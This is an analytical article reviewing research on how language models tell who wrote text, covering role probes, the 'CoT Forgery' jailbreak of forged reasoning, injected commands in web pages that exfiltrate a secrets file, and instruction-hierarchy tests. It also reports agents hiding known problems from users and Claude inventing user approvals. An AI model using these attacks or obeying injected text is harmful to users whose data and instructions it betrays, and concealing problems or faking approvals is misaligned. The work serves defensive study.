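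In other results from the study, agents followed bad advice even though they knew who gave it. One agent wrote that it had to obey the user, and another complied despite reservations. In simulated customer service, agents noted the problem with the user's request in their private reasoning in 92.1% of conversations on average. But in 23% to 34% of those conversations, depending on the model, they never told the user.

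### A human memory test for models

With logs like these, readers have to infer the source judgement from an agent's wording. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, asked for it directly, using a word-pair test closely resembling the one Garrison and colleagues gave to people. On half the trials the model received both words and had to copy the second, and on the others it had to supply the second word itself. It also rated how closely the two words were related. It then had to say whether the second word was "external" (provided by the task) or "internal" (its own), and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

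The researchers tested six models that anyone can download. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, in two sizes (12 and 27 billion parameters), each with and without extra training for low-precision arithmetic. The other two were Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and the larger Llama 4, which uses only part of its network for each token. All six are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

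In the first experiment, the question about the source came immediately after the word. The model answered the four parts either in a single reply or in successive turns. Every model identified its own words correctly every time. This was easy because the request with the missing word and the model's answer were both nearby in the string.

Accuracy on external words varied much more. Llama 3.3 classified 94.4% of them correctly in a single reply and 100% in successive turns. The smaller standard Gemma got only 47.9% right in successive turns, where guessing would give 50%.

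Many of these errors began with a failure to copy the word. If the task provides "pillow" and the model writes "blanket", the model has in a sense produced the word itself, so "internal" is not clearly wrong. Most models nearly always identified the source of a word they had copied correctly. The exception was the smaller Gemma, whose copying errors fell from 63.2% in a single reply to 10.4% in successive turns, while its source accuracy on correctly copied words fell from 100% to 53.5%.

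The second experiment put all the word pairs first and all the source questions afterwards. A session had either 10 pairs followed by 10 questions or 20 followed by 20. In half the sessions, the model was told after each answer whether it was right. Each model completed 200 sessions in each of the four conditions, for a total of 72,000 source judgements across all models.

The delay reversed the result. Without feedback, the models correctly classified 76.3% of external words but only 38.5% of their own. Copying errors did not explain the result this time, since accuracy on correctly copied external words was similar, at 79.1%. Like people who show the "it had to be you" effect, the models tended to attribute their own words to someone else.

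The resemblance to human forgetting is loose, because a model does not have to remember the earlier part of a conversation that is still in its input. A person taking the same test with the full transcript open on the desk would get nearly everything right. Some models may not have had the full transcript. Ranjan and colleagues left the maximum input length at the default of the software that ran the models, and any session that exceeded it would have lost its earliest pairs. But Llama 3.3 did well under the same general policy, so enough of the transcript must have remained, at least in its sessions.

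The test also differs from prompt injection in what the model can learn from the tags. The model writes the second word in its reply whether it copies or invents it, so copied and invented words both appear under the assistant tag. To tell them apart, the model has to check whether the word was already in the message it was answering. A model could fail at this and still recognise that a web page is not the user.

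### Discrimination and guessing

A score of 38.5% on its own words could mean that a model knows very little about where the words came from and usually answers "external" when unsure. To separate knowledge from guessing, we can use a simple model of source judgement, of the same know-or-guess kind as the estimate for the nightclub witnesses. Let H be the share of external words that the models call external, and F the share of their own words that they call external. Suppose they know the source of a word with probability d, and otherwise guess "external" with probability a. Then

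H = d + (1 − d)a

F = (1 − d)a

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives discrimination, d = H − F. The bias is then a = F / (1 − d). Without feedback, F is 61.5%, because the models recognised only 38.5% of their own words.

| | H | F | Discrimination d | Bias a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 61.5% | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 43.3% | 0.13 | 0.50 |

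On this reading, with or without feedback, the models could identify the source of only about one word in seven and guessed the rest. Feedback mainly changed the guesses, which went from 72% "external" to an even split. Recognition of their own words rose from 38.5% to 56.7%, but recognition of external words fell by slightly more, so overall accuracy dropped from 57.4% to 56.6%.

The calculation assumes that the models recognise both kinds of word equally well. Without that assumption there are three unknowns and only two equations, but we can still put limits on the bias. Knowing the source of some external words can only raise H above a, and knowing the source of some of the models' own words can only lower F below a. So a must lie between F and H, which is 0.62 to 0.76 without feedback and 0.43 to 0.57 with it. Because these ranges do not overlap, the average guess must have shifted,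 even if the models recognised one kind of word better than the other.

A more serious problem is that the average covers six models that behaved very differently. Ranjan and colleagues analysed each model separately using signal detection theory, which treats evidence about the source as a matter of degree. Its measure of discrimination, d′, is the number of standard deviations between the two kinds of word on the scale of evidence. A model that cannot distinguish them at all scores 0.

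Without feedback, most of the models had a d′ close to 0, but Llama 3.3 scored 2.01 in the shorter sessions and 1.62 in the longer ones. An unbiased model with a d′ of 2.01 classifies about 84% of each kind correctly, which gives a d of about 0.69. One model in six at that level would add 0.11 to the average, so Llama 3.3 could account for most of the pooled 0.15. At the other extreme, the larger Gemma with low-precision training labelled all of its own words external in 376 of its 400 sessions without feedback.

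With feedback, Llama 3.3's score in the shorter sessions rose to 2.28, while the smaller standard Gemma's fell to −0.95. A model with no information would score about 0, so the negative score means Gemma could tell the sources apart to some extent but got the answers the wrong way round. Gemma's negative score also lowers the pooled d, so the flat average could hide some improvement in the other models.

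Ranjan and colleagues argue that feedback did more than change how readily the models answered "external", and that it improved their attribution of their own words. The separate results support the first claim, because a change in guessing alone would not invert Gemma's answers. They support the claim of improved attribution less strongly, because Llama 3.3 was already good at the task and improved only modestly, and a change in guessing alone would produce about the same rise in average accuracy on the models' own words.

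The models' stated confidence was little help in spotting mistakes. It depended mostly on which model was answering. Once the researchers controlled for the model and the experimental conditions, confidence was about the same for wrong answers as for right ones. In the shorter sessions, Llama 3.3 with feedback even tended to be slightly more confident when it was wrong. If larger models are similar, asking an agent whether it is sure the user approved something would not be much of a check.

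### Noticing words that somebody else wrote

Some larger models show signs of recognising what they did and did not write. The usual way to test this is with a prefill, which is text that somebody else places in the model's reply as if the model had written it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test in which researchers inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. In the next turn, the model said the reply had been an accident.

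To test whether the model was only reacting to "bread" looking odd in the conversation, the researchers kept the text the same and added a pattern representing bread to the model's activations before the inserted reply. The model then accepted the word as intentional, so its answer must have depended partly on its internal state before the reply. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and some other models showed it to a lesser degree.

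The result is good evidence against the idea that these models judge only by how the text looks, but it doesn't prove that they remember intending to say something. The added activation might have made bread seem relevant to the conversation, so the model accepted the word because it now fitted. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an essay on this line of research, calls the recent results very suggestive but warns that people are primed to read too much into them. Follow-up experiments suggest that models can often detect that something unusual has happened in their processing without reliably identifying what it was.

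Open models seem to do less well when the inserted text is harmful. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) examined attacks in which someone writes a compliant opening to the model's reply so that it will continue with an answer it would normally refuse. Using four safety benchmarks, the study asked ten models with 3 to 70 billion parameters about such replies afterwards. None reliably recognised that the reply was not its own doing, and on average the models claimed to have intended 27.3% of the replies.

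That figure has the same weakness as a raw accuracy score. A model that disowned 73% of all harmful replies, including any it had produced unprompted, would get the same result without telling its own replies from the others. The researchers also found that the signal came largely from the models' reasoning about safety and refusal. A model may infer that it did not write instructions for making a weapon because it refuses such requests. That inference is sensible, but it would not help the model notice that somebody had changed a restaurant recommendation.

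Two LessWrong studies from 2026, *Prefill awareness* and *Spontaneous introspection in conversation tampering*, report that models can sometimes tell when somebody has tampered with their earlier output, though the ability seems limited to large models. Ye and colleagues accept that this happens, but in their experience models object mainly when the inserted text is unusual or logically inconsistent. They take this as a further sign that models rely on style.

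The choice between detecting origin and detecting unfamiliar style leaves out a third kind of evidence. While reading a reply, a model can compare each word with what it would have predicted at that point. This comparison reflects much more than style. A sentence can have the right tone and still be one the model would almost never have written, because it contradicts the plan in the reasoning just before it.

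We can write this as a comparison of probabilities. Suppose a model has to decide whether it wrote a reply t or somebody substituted it. The odds that the reply is its own are

odds after reading t = odds before × P(t | model) / P(t | substitute)

Here P(t | model) is the chance that the model would have written t at that point in the conversation, and P(t | substitute) is the chance that someone replacing the reply would have chosen t. "Bread" in the wrong place has a very low P(t | model), so the model should deny writing it. Adding the representation of bread beforehand plausibly raises that probability, and the model accepts the word as its own. For a model that normally refuses, harmful replies also have a low P(t | model).

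By the same formula, detection has to fail if somebody runs the same model on the same conversation a second time and replaces its reply with the new one. Both probabilities are then equal, so the odds do not change. Greater skill would not help, because the model's activations depend only on its weights and the string, and neither shows which of two equally likely replies came first. The best test of whether a model detects anything beyond improbable text would therefore use inserted replies that the model was about as likely to have written as the originals. If the model could still pick them out, the string would have to contain some other trace of the original.

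The model's earlier reasoning is one such trace. If it is still in the string and leads to a different reply from the one shown, the substitution is easier to notice. But harnesses often delete it. LessWrong users quoting the companies' documentation have pointed out that many reasoning models lose their earlier reasoning when a new user message arrives. According to Anthropic's documentation, this happens to its older Opus and Sonnet models and all its Haiku models, while Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and later versions keep the reasoning by default. All else being equal, models that keep it should be better at noticing altered replies.

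Role tags cannot help a model detect altered replies, because whoever controls the conversation history can put the substitute under the assistant tag too, which someone who writes a web page cannot do. Tags could have shown that Claude wrote the approvals it invented, since those probably sat under the correct tag. The probability of the words could not show this, because "Yes, please commit" is exactly what a user would say, and Claude had just shown that it was likely to write the same words.

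## What role probes show about how models identify speakers

Ye and colleagues (ICML 2026) used role probes to find out how much models rely on role tags. They also checked whether the probe scores predicted which attacks would succeed.

### Separating the tag from the style

A probe trained on ordinary chats could identify roles correctly by detecting questions, without detecting any effect of the tags. If researchers then applied it to a web page with a hidden request, a high user score might mean that the model had mistaken the request for the user's, or only that the text was a request.

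Ye and colleagues avoided this by training on text that belongs to no role. They took passages from web pages, such as an advertisement for a beginners' barbecue class, and put a copy of each passage inside each of the five tags. Since the words are identical, the probe can distinguish the copies only by how the tag changes the activations of the words after it. For each model they used 250 passages of 1,024 tokens, which made 1,250 tagged copies and about 1.28 million tokens.

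The probe could also have identified the role from the text's position. Many models reason inside the assistant's turn before they answer, so the assistant copies needed a reasoning block before the text, which would have made the text start later than in the other copies. Ye and colleagues put random filler of varying length in that block and added matching filler to the start of the other roles' copies. They discarded the activations of the filler and the tags, so the probe could not succeed by recognising a tag token.

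For a token t with activation h(t), the probe's score for reasoning is

CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | h(t))

CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for a model's reasoning. Userness, Toolness, Assistantness and Systemness are the corresponding probabilities for the other roles. Ye and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer they studied and mostly report results from a middle layer.

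To be used, a probe had to identify the tags accurately on web text it had not seen and identify the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations. Passing the first check shows that the tags can be decoded from the model's activations. Passing the second is less informative because tag and style agree in those conversations, so a probe that responded to either would pass.

### One conversation under three sets of tags

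Changing the tags in a conversation without changing the words separates the effect of the tags from the effect of style. Ye and colleagues did this with a short conversation about gardening. A user asks gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters, how to grow tomatoes, and then where and when a beginner in Austin, Texas, should plant them. The model reasons before each answer. The researchers ran the conversation through the model with its correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside user tags, as if the user had typed all of it. The table gives the average score each kind of text received for its original role.

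| Text and score | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning: CoTness | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User's messages: Userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Model's replies: Assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |

With the correct tags, the probe clearly distinguished the reasoning, which averaged 85% CoTness, from the user's messages (3%) and the replies (5%). Removing the tags hardly changed the reasoning's CoTness, even though the probe had learned only from the effects of tags. Under user tags, the reasoning still scored 85% for CoTness and only 2% for Userness.

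Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has no separate features for "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning". The tag and the style both move the activations in the same direction, and when they conflict, style has the larger effect. In a footnote, they say more cautiously that the two overlap along the direction the probe reads. The two could differ along other directions that the probe ignores, and later layers might use those.

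Small differences in the table probably mean little. The user's messages were under user tags in both the correctly tagged version and the version with everything under user tags, yet their Userness rose from 74% to 82%. Something else in the string must have caused that eight-point rise, so a two-point change in CoTness is too small to interpret.

In this experiment, "style" covers order as well as wording. The conversation kept its order when the tags were removed, so the model may have used the fact that each stretch of reasoning still followed a question and preceded an answer. gpt-oss-20b is also not a typical model. Ye and colleagues say in their essay that every model they tested separated user text from assistant text well, but that a linear probe can pick out reasoning in fewer of them. They add that gpt-oss-20b does especially well on all the roles.

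A reasoning tag changes which words are likely to come next, even when the text inside it is an advertisement for a barbecue class, so the probe may partly have learned to detect an expectation that reasoning will follow. Text that sounds like reasoning would raise the same expectation under any tag, and it would get a high CoTness score even if the model had made no mistake about who wrote it. Reading from a middle layer reduces this problem, because activations in later layers carry more information about the next word, but it doesn't remove it. The score is more interesting if it also predicts the model's behavior.

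### User messages under the tool tag

Ye and colleagues used 200 conversations and four open models to reproduce the conflict between tag and style that occurs in an indirect injection. They took the user messages from two public collections of real chats and had each model write its own replies, so that the probes measured its reaction to its own writing. They scored each conversation twice, once with the correct tags and once with the whole conversation inside tool tags.

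If the tags determined the role, the user's messages would score close to 0% Userness and 100% Toolness under the tool tag. The last column gives the fall in the log-odds of Userness, calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Userness, user tags | Toolness, user tags | Userness, tool tags | Toolness, tool tags | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 9.3% | 3.9 |
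| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 3.8% | 85.2% | 10.1% | 0.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 5.3% | 78.7% | 18.2% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 4.1% | 75.7% | 19.5% | 0.5 |

Userness stayed above 75% and Toolness below 20% in all four models. The tool tag had even less effect on the models' own replies, whose Assistantness was between 85% and 98%. The pattern held from the early layers to the last, so later layers do not use the tag to correct an early judgment based on style.

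The 99.7% for gpt-oss-20b is much higher than the 74% in the gardening conversation, but the two figures are not comparable. Ye and colleagues put the score for random guessing here at about a third, which implies that the probes were choosing among three roles. With fewer roles to choose from, a probe has fewer wrong ones to assign probability to.

Percentages are a poor way to compare how much the tag matters in different models, because a score near 100% has little room to move. Log-odds avoid this. The odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. For gpt-oss-20b, changing the tag from user to tool lowers the log-odds by

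ln(0.997 / 0.003) − ln(0.876 / 0.124) = 5.81 − 1.96 = 3.85

For gpt-oss-120b, the same change gives

ln(0.882 / 0.118) − ln(0.852 / 0.148) = 2.01 − 1.75 = 0.26

In the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, the odds that a token counts as the user's fall from about 332 to 1 to about 7 to 1. In the larger one they fall only from 7.5 to 1 to 5.8 to 1. The tags therefore have an effect, and it is larger in gpt-oss-20b, the model in which Ye and colleagues first showed style overriding the tags. Even there, style has more influence. When text has a tool tag but is written in a user's style, Userness is about nine times as high as Toolness.

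The calculation is only illustrative, because averaging over many tokens can hide large changes. Suppose 85% of a model's tokens fall from 99.99% Userness to 99%, while the other 15% stay at 20%. Most tokens have dropped by 4.6 in log-odds, but the average only falls from 88.0% to 87.2%, a drop of less than 0.1 in log-odds. A model like gpt-oss-120b could therefore be more sensitive to tags than its averages indicate. About half of the extra Toolness in gpt-oss-120b also replaced Assistantness rather than Userness, so the ratio of Userness to Toolness fell by more, from 23 to 8, which is 1.0 in log terms. But the same comparison gives more than 5 for gpt-oss-20b, so a large difference between the models remains.

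The tags must also have a larger effect on neutral text than they have here. If they shifted the odds by only 0.3 on web text, the gpt-oss-120b probe could hardly have beaten guessing, and Ye and colleagues would have rejected it. Apart from the averaging problem, the most likely explanation is that a tag matters most when the words give no hint of the speaker. An advertisement for a barbecue class could appear anywhere in the string, so the tag is the only evidence of who is speaking. A request for homework help already sounds like a user, so the tag matters less.

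Models give role tags little weight, even though the tags are a reliable signal. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that the correct rule is very simple. The model only has to look back to the most recent genuine tag, which a two-layer network could do. But a model trained on ordinary conversations has no particular reason to learn this rule, because style gives nearly the same answers in those conversations. Training the probes on ordinary chats would have caused the same problem. Only text whose style doesn't match its tag can show which rule a model has learned, and there was little such text before attackers started writing it.

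### Forged reasoning

Because models readily follow their own reasoning, Ye and colleagues built an attack that imitates it, called CoT Forgery. They had a second language model write a passage that imitated the target's reasoning and concluded that a harmful request was allowed. They then sent the request and the passage together as an ordinary user message. They tried each request once, did not revise failed attempts, and had no access to the target's weights.

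They developed the attack in late 2025 for an OpenAI red-teaming contest, which they won. They mainly targeted six OpenAI models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, the models complied with at most 4% of the bare requests. With the forged reasoning attached, success rates exceeded 80% for the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and ranged from 17% to 52% for the GPT-5 models. The average was about 60%.

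OpenAI had trained several of these models to reason explicitly about its safety policies, which gave their reasoning a distinctive style and might have made that reasoning unusually easy to imitate. But the same attack, without changes, also succeeded 92% of the time against GLM-4.6, 84% against Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% against MiniMax-M2, all from Chinese developers.

The attack also worked on agents. Ye and colleagues gave each model a command line and a file of passwords and other secrets, and asked it to summarise a web page. They hid a command to upload the file in 100 Wikipedia pages, and made a second version of each page with forged reasoning after the command. They counted any attempt to upload the file as a success, even if it failed. The plain command succeeded at most 2% of the time, except against gpt-oss-20b (26%). With the forged reasoning, the success rate was between 56%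 and 70% for every model. In the example they publish, the user had warned the agent that the page might contain malicious commands.

These rates show that the attack is effective, but not that the models mistook the passage for their own reasoning. They might have read it as the user's argument and found it convincing. Ye and colleagues tested this by replacing the plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as that the request was acceptable because the user was wearing a green shirt. The absurd versions succeeded 60% of the time and the plausible ones 63%. If the models had been evaluating the passage as the user's argument, the absurd versions should have succeeded much less often.

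They also had the language model that wrote the forgeries rewrite each one in plainer language, keeping the justification but removing the clipped sentences and stock phrases of the target's reasoning. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, with a sharp drop in every model. So the forgeries' success depended heavily on style and hardly at all on the quality of the argument, as we would expect if the models were using style to identify their own reasoning.

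However, a rewrite changes many things at once. For example, a plain statement that a harmful request is allowed may look more like the jailbreaks in a model's training data. To narrow down the cause, Ye and colleagues changed one feature of the style at a time in tests on gpt-oss-20b.

| Change to the forged reasoning | CoTness | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Replace "we" and "us" | 75% | 58% |
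| Replace the most characteristic two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
| Replace the five most characteristic phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Turn clipped sentences into ordinary prose | 42% | 26% |
| Remove all of these features | 20% | 10% |

Sentence structure mattered most, but replacing one two-word phrase still lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points. That change seems unlikely to have made the argument less convincing. The starting rate of 61% does not fit well with the main test, where gpt-oss-20b was above 80%, so the drops are more informative than the rates themselves.

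One of the cues was a missing space. In gpt-oss-20b's format, reasoning starts immediately after a tag, so an opening "The" has no space before it and is a different token from a "The" in the middle of a line. The version without the space raised CoTness strongly, and the other version did not. This cue comes from how the software assembles the string, not from tone or vocabulary, and the model has learned to associate it with the role.

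### Probe scores and attack success

Ye and colleagues used the probes to measure how gpt-oss-20b represented the forgeries from the StrongREJECT test. Although the forgeries were under user tags, they averaged only 3% Userness and 79% CoTness, higher than the 68% CoTness of the model's real reasoning. The researchers suggest this is because the forgeries contained more of the typical features of reasoning than real reasoning does. The plainer rewrites averaged 29% CoTness and 63% Userness, so the probe mostly assigned them to their actual role, the user's.

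The forgeries' CoTness started low and climbed over the course of the passage, which suggests that the model accumulates evidence about the speaker as it reads. Ye and colleagues speculate that this might make long attacks more effective, because the confusion has more time to build up, but they did not test it.

The researchers then tested whether the CoTness score predicted an attack's success. They had 626 attempts, because each of the 313 requests came with an original forgery and a plainer rewrite. When they grouped the attempts by CoTness, the attack succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest group and 90% in the highest, with a fairly steady rise in between. The score comes from the input alone, before the model has written anything, so it can't be a consequence of the model's decision to comply.

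The range doesn't settle whether role confusion causes the attacks to succeed, because the sample combines two very different kinds of attempt. The original forgeries have high CoTness and usually succeed, while the rewrites have low CoTness and usually fail. Success would rise steeply with any score that distinguished the two styles, even if that score couldn't predict which forgeries within a style would work.

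Mogford, a professional red-teamer, repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with a single consumer graphics card and posted the results on LessWrong. The effects were in the same direction as in the original experiments but differed in size. One of the main measurements of style was about 67% at the middle layer that Ye and colleagues used, and about 87% at an earlier layer. Mogford used only 16 harmful requests, so the results are good evidence that the effect exists, but not of exactly how strong it is.

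### Commands that claim to come from the user

Most injections against agents use a hidden command that could pass for the user's, rather than forged reasoning. The theory predicts that the command's Userness should determine how often it works. Ye and colleagues could not test this by removing the style, because users don't share a single style. Rewording the command would also have confounded the test, because a model might refuse one wording simply because it resembled an attack from training.

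They kept the command fixed and varied the text around it, using 212 frames. Of these, 73 stated in plain words where the command came from, 42 imitated the chat formats of other models, 67 were small variations on such formats, and 30 did not indicate a speaker. Some frames attributed the command to the user, others to the assistant or a tool. In each of 1,000 trials, they put the command in a randomly chosen frame, hid it in one of ten Wikipedia articles and asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise the page. They measured Userness only on the words of the command.

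The claim that a command came from the user was enough on its own to change how the model represented the command. Frames that named the user made up 24% of all frames but all of the top 5% by Userness. The attack succeeded in 2% of trials in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. So the model's representation of the speaker depends on claims in the surrounding text as well as style, and an attacker can write those claims as easily as the command itself.

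Perhaps frames that name the user are just better attacks, and Userness only reflects which frame the command was in. To check this, Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of success from several factors at once. They included both Userness and the role that the frame claimed:

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if the frame claims user) − 0.64 (if it claims tool)

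Here Userness runs from 0 to 1, and frames that claim to be the assistant are the baseline. An increase of 10 percentage points in Userness adds 0.6 to the log-odds of success, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8 (plausibly from about 1.4 to 2.4, given the standard error). At the same level of Userness, claiming to be the user instead of the assistant multiplies the odds by 2.3, which is about the same effect as a 14-point increase in Userness.

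This is better evidence than the forged-reasoning trend because the command never changes, and Userness still predicts success among frames that claim the same speaker, which often differ only in punctuation and spacing. However, the claimed role still has an effect after controlling for Userness, so the probe doesn't capture everything that makes these attacks work. Either the probe imperfectly measures how the model identifies the speaker, or the claim also affects success in some other way.

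The text surrounding a command probably also affects how the model identifies its speaker. In the earlier agent attacks with forged reasoning, the hidden command averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness. User messages under the tool tag had scored 76% to 88% Userness, but those tool results contained only a conversation. When an encyclopedia article surrounds the command, there is more evidence that it didn't come from the user. The forged reasoning on the same pages still averaged 84% CoTness, perhaps because its style is much more distinctive than a user's.

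In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted the probes to two newer open models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, and measured Systemness instead of Userness. The scores separated successful injections from harmless text better than they separated failed injections from harmless text, although the difference was small on Gemma.

### Larger and newer models

Ye and colleagues probed four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and ran both tests of whether the scores predict an attack's success on the smallest one. Outsiders cannot probe closed models such as GPT-5, because the method needs access to the activations. The only evidence of confusion in those models comes from the attacks, whose results date from late 2025.

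Those results no longer describe the leading models. In their essay, last updated in June 2026, Ye and colleagues say that the leading closed models can now mostly resist forged reasoning. They think the models have learned to treat reasoning that doesn't sound like their own as suspect, but still do not identify the role from the tag. They give no figures for this. If they are right, the models still rely on style and have only become stricter about it, like people who adopt a stricter criterion without getting better at telling sources apart. If a model also treats its own reasoning as suspect, it may act on it less consistently, and people who read the reasoning would then learn less about why the model acted as it did.

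Edelman and colleagues tested newer closed models without probes by asking them who had sent a message. They gave the model a conversation, picked a few words that occurred in it only once, and asked whether the message containing those words was a tool result. In one version, they merged several real messages into one so that the content suggested the wrong speaker. In another, they filled the messages with random web text, so the content suggested no speaker, and added imitation role tags made of ordinary characters.

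All the models were often fooled, but by different things. The imitation tags fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. The content fooled GPT-5.4 more often than the tags did. Style therefore seems to be one of several cues, and its weight varies by model. Edelman and colleagues also call the original probes an inconsistent tool for interpreting models, and they trained their own on whole conversations instead of single messages.

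The result for Gemini 3.6 Flash goes against the strongest version of Ye and colleagues' claim that style overrides structure. But it doesn't show that the model reads the real tags reliably, because a model that did would have ignored the imitations.

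## Misattribution, disobedience and misplaced trust

An agent that follows a command hidden in a web page may have mistaken it for the user's, or it may have identified the source correctly and followed the command anyway. An agent can also ignore every command on the page and still act on a false claim there. These failures can lead to the same wrong action, but they need different remedies.

### Three routes to the same mistake

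Suppose the town library is closed on Sundays. A user asks an agent to copy the opening hours into a calendar, and the agent adds an entry for Sunday from ten to four. Somebody has tampered with the library's page, which could have caused the wrong entry in several ways.

The page might contain a casual line that the user could have typed, asking for Sunday too. The agent takes it for a follow-up to the user's request and adds the entry. This is misattribution, and the agent's only mistake is about who was speaking.

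Or the agent might note in its reasoning that the request for an extra entry comes from the page, and add the entry anyway. This is disobedience, because the agent identifies the source correctly but doesn't apply the rule against following instructions in tool text.

The page might instead contain no instructions, only a table of hours that somebody has changed to falsely list the library as open on Sunday. The agent knows that the hours come from the page, where the user sent it to look, but it misplaces its trust by believing them.

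These three failures need different fixes. An agent that could always tell who had written what would no longer mistake the casual line for the user's. This wouldn't help the disobedient agent, which already knew who had written what, or the trusting agent, which still wouldn't know that the library hours were wrong. Stricter training in the order of authority would help the disobedient agent, but it could make misattribution worse, because an agent that mistakes a line for the user's would be even more willing to follow it. The trusting agent needs a second source, such as the council's own list of library hours.

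The failures can also combine. If the page says that the user has already agreed to a Sunday entry, an agent may know that this text comes from the page, believe it, and act on a wish the user never had. People fall for the same trick when a stranger writes to say that their boss wants an invoice paid. Some of the frames that Ye and colleagues put around a command explicitly attributed it to the user, and these may have worked partly this way.

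### What behaviour alone can show

Early evidence that models ignore the order of authority came from their output. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 on pairs of contradictory formatting instructions. For example, the system message might ask for at least ten sentences while the user asked for a blog post of fewer than five. The 1,200 basic prompts combined 100 tasks with six kinds of contradiction, each in two versions, swapping which instruction came from the system and which from the user. Given only one instruction, the models followed it between 75% and 91% of the time. Given both, they followed the system's instruction on average between 9.6% (Qwen2.5-7B) and 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of the time.

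Some of the models' behaviour had little to do with who was speaking. Even when nothing indicated which instruction should win, all six models preferred lower case to capitals and at least ten sentences to fewer than five. But when the researchers labelled the instructions and stated which took priority, Llama 3.1 70B's compliance rose from 14.2% to 79.7%, so it could evidently resolve the conflict with that help. Without it, the model either had not identified which instruction came from the system or had identified it but given its source no weight.

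The models seldom mentioned the contradiction. Llama 3.1 70B did so most often, in 20.3% of its replies. Of those replies, 37.7% followed the user's instruction and 30.7% followed the system's. GPT-4o mentioned the contradiction in 12.0% of its replies. Those replies almost never followed the user's instruction, but about half satisfied neither instruction. Geng and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's behaviour to OpenAI's training in the instruction hierarchy. Even replies that mention the contradiction are weak evidence of disobedience, because a model can detect that two instructions conflict without identifying who gave each one.

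*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to conversation history and tool results, with 3,538 examples in nine tasks. It ran each task in three forms: all instructions in one message, instructions split across roles without a conflict, and instructions split across roles with a lower-ranking instruction that conflicted with a higher-ranking one. The table gives the average scores.

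| Model | One message | Split, no conflict | Split, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

Qwen-2 scored highest of the open models. Llama lost more than 13 points just because its instructions arrived in separate roles, so its poor score is not entirely due to a failure to rank them. The scoring also penalised models that asked for clarification or carried out both instructions, though arguably neither is disobedience. Still, when an attacker's instruction appeared in a tool result, GPT-4o scored 62.5 and GPT-4o mini scored zero. GPT-4o scored 99.0 when the tool result contained no conflicting instruction.

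In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) examined the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to try to separate noticing a conflict from resolving it. Using an enlarged set of Geng and colleagues' prompts, Zeng estimated how strongly each instruction pushed the model towards the first word of its answer. The two instructions pushed in opposite directions in 25.6% of cases when the system and the user disagreed, and in 16.4% when the user's message contained both instructions, one backed by a majority and the other by a minority. Among these opposed cases, the system apparently prevailed over the user only 10.9% of the time, while the majority prevailed over the minority 71.7% of the time.

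Zeng concludes that the model detects conflicts between system and user instructions but doesn't consistently resolve them in the system's favour, which would be disobedience. But the measurement doesn't show that the model distinguished the system from the user, because two contradictory instructions should pull the answer in opposite directions even if the model attributes both to the user.

### The argument for misattribution

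Ye and colleagues hold that earlier work left open whether the failure was one of perception or obedience, and that their probes show it to be perceptual. We can set out their case as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. How far a text may direct a model should depend on where the text came from.
2. Models judge where text came from by cues that an attacker controls.
3. That judgement causes them to comply with injections.
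4. Therefore, a model that judged the source correctly would not comply.

### Authority and reliability

The obvious objection to the opening premise is that a model may rightly trust some tools more than it trusts the user. If a user says an account holds £500 and the bank's records show £50, the agent should believe the records. But only the user has the right to tell the agent to make a payment. So a source's right to give instructions is separate from its reliability as evidence, and a single ranking from system down to tool cannot represent both.

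| Source | Right to give instructions | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| The user | High | High on what the user wants, lower on the account balance |
| The bank's records | None | High on the account balance |
| A stranger's web page | None | Unknown until the agent checks it |
| A notice the user said to follow | Limited to what the user had in mind | Depends on who wrote it |

The last row describes a real difficulty. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which the user asks an agent to read a file of notices from a landlord and follow them. A notice in the file announces a rent increase, so the agent should raise the monthly payment. It should not follow an injected request in the same file to change who receives the money. Both instructions arrive as tool text under the same tag, but the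 user has authorised only the payment increase.

These cases complicate the premise without refuting it. The agent still has to know that the balance came from the bank and the notice from the landlord before it can decide what to do with either. But the tool tag is too coarse for this, since it covers both the bank's records and a stranger's web page. In the latest version of their paper, Ye and colleagues describe roles as overloaded, because the same tags have to represent trust, possible threats, identity and writing style.

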